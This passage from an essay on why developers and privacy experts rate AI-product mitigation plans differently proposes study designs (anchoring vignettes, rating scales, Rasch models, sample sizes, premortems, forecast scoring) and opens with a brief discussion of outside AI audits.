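Outside checks may soon be more common. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors before there is an agreed definition of an adequate control.

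Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could commit to outside audits and then pick auditors who lack the expertise or independence to give meaningful assurance. An auditor who depends on the company for future work also has a reason to be lenient.

Much will depend on whether the auditors check procedures or results. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, an auditor could confirm that the company has installed it, assigned someone to maintain it, and kept the right records. A company could pass that audit with a filter that misses most attacks. If the auditor also sent the filter a large set of disguised dangerous requests and counted how many got through, that would test whether the company's confidence was justified, and a gap might not go unnoticed for eleven months.

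## How a study could separate the explanations, and what reviewers can do meanwhile

The developers and experts in the Privy study answered different questions about the plans, and nobody checked which plans worked. A study that fixed both problems could show how much of the gap in ratings comes from each explanation. It would need many more people than the Privy study had, but reviewers can use parts of the design now.

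### One question, one scale and one meaning of "effective"

Everyone in the study would use the same definition of an effective plan. For example, in Dynamic Audience Selection, the Privy product in which an AI helps decide who sees a post, one risk is that a post reaches people the user meant to leave out. Researchers could define a plan as effective if it would at least halve the number of unintended recipients, provided the team builds exactly what the plan describes. All raters would respond to the statement "This plan is effective against this risk" on one six-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They would also predict the percentage reduction, which researchers can check later.

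The study could run like this:

1. Developers who aren't privacy experts write the plans and rate them once they have finished editing.
2. Each developer also rates several plans by other developers, with the names removed.
3. Privacy experts rate the same final texts.
4. Before rating, some of the experts (picked at random) also read a transcript of the author explaining the plan.
5. Researchers try out the measures they can test and compare the results with everyone's predictions.

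An outcome test is feasible for P8's idea of showing users a sample of the contacts who will see a post. Researchers could build a mock-up and plant mistakes in the AI's choice of audience. They would show the sample to a random half of the users, then compare how many unintended recipients each half's posts reach. Testing P3's recording notice would be much slower, and some measures may have no practical test.

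### An invented set of results

Suppose the average scores come out as follows:

| Raters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Authors rating their own plans | 4.8 |
| Other practitioners | 4.4 |
| Experts who heard the author's reasoning | 4.2 |
| Experts who read only the plan | 3.9 |

The full gap is 0.9 points, from 4.8 to 3.9. Ownership accounts for 0.4 of it, since the other practitioners have similar training but didn't write the plan. The remaining 0.5 is the gap between those practitioners and the experts. It shrinks by 0.3 when experts hear the reasoning, which leaves 0.2 for causes such as a stricter standard or better knowledge of how privacy measures fail.

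This breakdown is slightly too simple, because authors know the reasoning behind their plans and other practitioners don't. Adding a group of practitioners who hear the author's reasoning would separate the effect of ownership from that of inside knowledge. If this group's ratings averaged 4.6, ownership would account for only 0.2 points. These practitioners would rate the plans 0.4 points higher than experts with the same information (4.6 against 4.2), and missing information would explain the remaining 0.3 (4.2 against 3.9).

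Hearing the reasoning could also raise scores just because a fluent author can make a weak plan sound good. The outcome test would help detect this. If the experts who heard the reasoning predicted the results better than those who only read the plan, they probably learned something useful from it. If they predicted worse, the author may just have persuaded them to overrate the plan.

Each explanation leads to different expectations:

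| Explanation | Ratings | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overrate their plans | Authors score their own plans higher than equally informed practitioners do, or practitioners in general score plans higher than experts do | Measures do worse than developers predicted |
| Experts undervalue the plans | Experts' scores rise when they hear the reasoning | Measures do better than experts predicted |
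| The rating method creates the gap | The gap is large on Privy's original questions and small on the shared one | Developers and experts predicted similar results |

To test whether the rating method explains the gap, researchers would have to give some people in each group the original Privy questions. If the Privy questions produced a gap of 18 percentage points, the lower estimate for Privy, and the shared question produced a gap of 3, the questionnaires would be the main cause, though only the outcome test can show which group is mistaken.

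### Sample plans that everyone rates

Even when they fill in identical forms, a developer and an expert may use "agree" differently. Political scientists can detect such differences with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented characters. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also asked them the same question about five such characters. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and thinks nobody in government cares.

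In the raw answers, Mexican respondents reported having less say than Chinese respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office. The ranking reversed when King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the characters. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

The same method could work for mitigation plans. Everyone would rate a weak, a middling and a strong sample plan, along with the plan under review. The researcher would then replace each rater's score for the plan under review with its position among the samples, from 1 (below the weak one) to 7 (above the strong one). Even numbers are ties, so 4 means the rater scored the plan the same as the middling sample.

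| | Developer's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sample plan | 3 | 1 |
| Middling sample plan | 5 | 3 |
| Strong sample plan | 6 | 5 |
| Plan under review | 5 | 3 |
| Position among the samples | 4 | 4 |

The developer's and the expert's ratings are two points apart on the original scale, but both think the plan is as good as the middling sample. If the expert had given the plan a 2, its position would be 3, between the weak and middling samples, and some disagreement would remain.

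The method depends on two assumptions. One is that people use the scale the same way for the samples and for the plan under review. An author who is lenient only towards their own plan breaks this assumption, so the correction would remove the author's general leniency but leave the favouritism. That suits this study, because favouritism is one of the things it is meant to measure.

The other assumption is that everyone sees the same level of quality in a given sample. This is more of a problem, because an expert who knows that most people click past notices may give a lower rating to a sample that relies on one. The correction would then treat the expert's knowledge as harshness and hide a real disagreement. Researchers could reduce this risk by stating results in the samples, such as "In a trial, this measure cut unintended recipients from 100 to 60." Raters would then only have to decide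 which answer fits a 40% reduction.

Political scientists also use vignettes to check experts' ratings. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* applies them to surveys in nine European countries and to an earlier study in which experts placed political parties on a left–right scale.

### A scale that describes what users do

Another approach is to replace "agree" and "disagree" with descriptions of what would happen. Psychologists call this a behaviourally anchored scale. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced the idea in 1963 for rating the work of nurses. A version for P8's sample of contacts might look like this:

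| Score | What users do with the sample | Unintended recipients removed before posting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost everyone dismisses it, or it shows hardly any mistakes | Under 10% |
| 2 | Some people read it and correct an occasional mistake | 10–24% |
| 3 | Many people read it but miss most mistakes | 25–49% |
| 4 | Most people read it and correct at least half of the mistakes | 50–74% |
| 5 | Most people check it carefully and miss few mistakes | 75–94% |
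| 6 | Nearly everyone corrects the audience before posting | 95% or more |

Scores of 4 and above match the definition of "effective" as at least halving the number of unintended recipients.

The rubric can also reveal that two people have different measures in mind. An expert who thinks the plan means a small random sample of contacts should choose 1, unless one visible mistake would prompt users to check the whole list. An author who meant the contacts the AI was least sure about might reasonably choose 4. They would quickly find out that the plan needs to specify which contacts it means.

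Writing a rubric takes time, and this one would be useless for a recording notice. A general rubric covers more measures but raises new problems. Saeri and colleagues used a five-level scale for the harm from AI risks, on which "substantial" could mean, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. They warn that the harms described at the same level may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. Small changes to the wording could also have moved some risks across the 10% threshold they used to compare chances of catastrophe.

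### Allowing for harsh raters

Researchers can estimate how harshly each rater scores if the raters judge overlapping sets of plans. A common method is the many-facet Rasch model, which in simple form is:

log odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = plan quality − rater harshness − difficulty of the step

Suppose a plan has a quality of 1, and the step from "slightly disagree" to "slightly agree" has a difficulty of 0. A rater of average harshness (0) is about 2.7 times as likely to choose "slightly agree" as "slightly disagree". For a rater with a harshness of 1.5, the ratio is only 0.6. The model therefore allows for the possibility that a 3 from the harsh rater and a 4 from the average one reflect the same opinion of the plan. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes this approach as treating raters as independent experts,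 each with their own level of harshness, rather than as machines that should all score alike.

*Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* applies a model of this kind to a real examination. It argues that correcting the scores is more manageable and fairer than training judges to be equally strict, and that training doesn't easily change how judges see things.

The model would also help measure the effect of ownership, because each author rates other people's plans too. If an author scores colleagues' plans 0.2 points higher than other practitioners do, and their own plan 0.6 points higher, then 0.2 is general generosity and about 0.4 is specific to their own plan.

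However, the model can't show that experts as a group are too harsh. According to Winsteps' *Fair average*, the software normally assumes that the raters' average severity is correct. An analyst with outside evidence that the whole panel is too strict must correct for it separately. For mitigation plans, that evidence would have to come from outcome tests.

### How many raters the study needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two groups with the same spread of scores, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent ratings in each group is:

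ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

If the standard deviation is 1.4, close to that of the Privy experts' scores, and the difference is half a point, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 7.84, or about 123 ratings per group.

Because one expert's ratings tend to be alike, the study needs more of them than it would if they were independent. If each expert gives 12 ratings that correlate at 0.3, it needs 4.3 times as many, or about 529 ratings from 45 experts in each group. Asking each expert for 24 ratings would only reduce that to 41 experts per group. Under the same assumptions, a study with 13 experts per group, the size of Privy's panel, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more.

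The smaller differences in the invented example would be much harder to detect:

| Difference to detect | Independent ratings per group | Experts per group, with 12 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 123 | 45 |
| 0.4 points | 193 | 70 |
| 0.3 points | 342 | 123 |

Having the same experts rate each plan before and after hearing the reasoning would be a more efficient way to measure its effect. If an expert's two scores for a plan correlate at 0.7, about 103 independent pairs of scores would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3. Some experts would have to rate the plans twice without hearing anything in between, since people may change a score simply because they are asked again.

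The study would also need more authors than Privy, which had 24. If each author rates three of their own plans, and those ratings also correlate at 0.3, it would take about 66 authors to get the equivalent of 123 independent ratings.

### Asking for a number

Reviewers can't wait for a study of this size, but they can stop asking developers whether they agree that a plan is effective and instead ask questions whose answers could later prove wrong. For P8's plan, a reviewer could ask what percentage of unintended recipients the sample would remove, or how likely it is to remove at least half.

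Research on spreadsheets shows why this helps. In a 1987 experiment by Polly Brown and John Gould, nine experienced people built 27 spreadsheets, 63% of which contained errors. On average, the builders were "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, points out that this answer was only a 4 on a five-point scale, so it might have meant moderate confidence.

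Panko instead asked students for the probability that they had made an error in their spreadsheet. The students who worked alone gave an average of 18%, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had made no errors, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

Asking for a number made the overconfidence easy to see but didn't correct it. In a second experiment with 55 students, Panko told about half how often earlier students had made errors on the same tasks. Before starting, the students who received this warning put their chance of an error at 56%, compared with 37% for the others. By the end, the estimates were 43% and 31%, a difference that could be due to chance.

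The warning may also have improved the work. A quarter of the students who received it (about seven of 28) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the others (about two of 27). The groups were small, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. If the organisation has kept records, a privacy reviewer could give a similar warning, for example by reporting how often earlier notices failed to change what managers did.

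Panko also found that students didn't think through how small risks add up. On average, they estimated a 12.5% chance of an error in a single cell. One of the spreadsheets needed 42 cells, so if errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 99.6%, far higher than the students' estimates for a whole spreadsheet.

Mitigation plans often depend on several steps all succeeding. Suppose an employee has a 90% chance of seeing a recording notice, then a 70% chance of understanding the risk, a 50% chance of objecting and a 50% chance that the objection succeeds. The notice then stops a manager's misuse only about 16% of the time. A developer could easily miss this when rating the plan as a whole, but may notice it when they have to estimate each step.

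### Asking how the plan could fail

In a premortem, an exercise developed by Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. *The Pre-Mortem*, an NWS handout based on one of Klein's books, allows about an hour. Team members make sure they know the plan, then pretend to see in a crystal ball that it has been a complete and embarrassing disaster. In Klein's 2007 version, each person works alone to list reasons for the failure, then the team shares them and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

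Imagining failure, as in a premortem, seems to lower confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to assess a university's plan to give users five days to change their email passwords in response to a possible security breach. Confidence fell more among students who did a premortem than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

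In an earlier experiment, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Collins reports in *The premortem* that doing a premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. But when the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The increase may have been reasonable if their solutions were good, but a reviewer could get quite different answers before and after people suggest fixes.

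Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to start with. A premortem would make a developer with a sound plan less confident too. Neither student experiment checked whether the new ratings were more accurate.

There is better evidence that premortems help people find problems. Collins describes an experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that a panel judged creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed in the usual way, and they proposed better changes. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on. That comes close to an outcome test, because those risks didn't depend on the panel's opinion.

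Collins also corrects a popular claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 study behind the figure found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened. It didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people in all, on basketball and fantasy football predictions, health goals and anagrams. Premortems reduced people's confidence, but also led them to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They did no more than other participants to improve their results. A developer might write "users ignored the notice" and leave the plan unchanged. For each reason given, a reviewer could ask the developer to change the plan or explain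 why no change would help, although Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this.

Developers may also hide problems if they expect a reviewer to use the list against them. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes an expert workshop on governing AI in which groups first looked for ways to misuse a proposed capability and then worked on fixes. The organisers thought that telling people about the second stage in advance made them more candid in the first. This is an observation from a pilot workshop, but reviewers can easily do the same, and it might reassure someone like P7, who worried about getting in trouble for having missed something.

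Past incidents can give a team ideas when it runs out of them. Participants in the RiskLens study by Tang and colleagues reported thinking about a broader range of risks after seeing related incidents. One participant, P2, started with technical risks and then added ethical and governance concerns. But thinking of more risks doesn't show that the participants would also find the weak points in a mitigation.

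A gentler alternative is an explanation prompt, which asks the developer to write out, step by step, how the measure reduces harm. The evidence for it is indirect. People rate their understanding of zips and locks lower after trying to explain them, but a developer's forecast about a privacy measure may not change in the same way. The prompt is still useful to a reviewer because it puts some of the developer's unwritten reasoning on paper.

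### A second rating and a record of results

Reviewers can reduce the effect of ownership with little effort by having another practitioner rate the plan. That person should score it before seeing the author's score, so that they aren't influenced by it. A colleague who knows the product can also catch missing details, though they may overlook the same privacy problems as the author.

The second rating can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first. In the planning study by Buehler and colleagues, the students were too optimistic and the observers too pessimistic, but the midpoint between the two groups' average forecasts was 7.0 days, close to the 6.8 the students actually took. Averaging works best when people err in opposite directions, as they did there, and helps much less if the author and the colleague are both too optimistic.

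Forecasts are most useful if someone later compares them with what happened. For each measure, a team could record the predicted probability that it will meet its target, who made the prediction, the date for checking it, and the result. A simple way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the measure met its target and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

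Suppose a team gives each of ten measures an 80% chance of meeting its target, and five succeed. The team's average Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the measures independent, five or fewer would succeed only about 3% of the time. Ten checked forecasts can therefore suggest that a team is too confident, although most teams will need a while to collect them.

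A team can similarly check its predictions of what will go wrong. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a clinic for patients on blood thinners and compared the risks that two structured methods predicted with risks identified by looking back. A privacy team could compare its premortem lists with later complaints and incidents.

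### Whether feedback makes people better calibrated

The evidence is mixed on whether developers would become more realistic once they saw their record. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course gave them repeated quizzes with feedback and taught them to assume an answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

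Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges for city populations, and the course made those ranges more realistic. But they were already underconfident on true-or-false questions, and they became more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general without making them better at telling when they were right. The study had no comparison group that skipped the course.

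Other results are mixed. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students forecasting American football games. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found no improvement from feedback in two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people.

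Even years of good feedback may not correct overconfidence. Tournament chess players have a public rating that changes with their results, yet *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* found that 3,388 of them thought they deserved, on average, 89 points more than they had. Within a year, only 11.3% of the overconfident players reached the rating they had claimed. The top players judged themselves accurately and the weakest overestimated themselves most, though regression to the mean could partly explain this pattern.

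Developers get much less feedback than chess players, so reviewers shouldn't count on a record of past forecasts to make them modest. Reviewers can still use the record to adjust a team's forecasts. If about half of the measures that a team gave an 80% chance of working have worked, reviewers should treat its next 80% forecast for a similar measure as roughly 50%.
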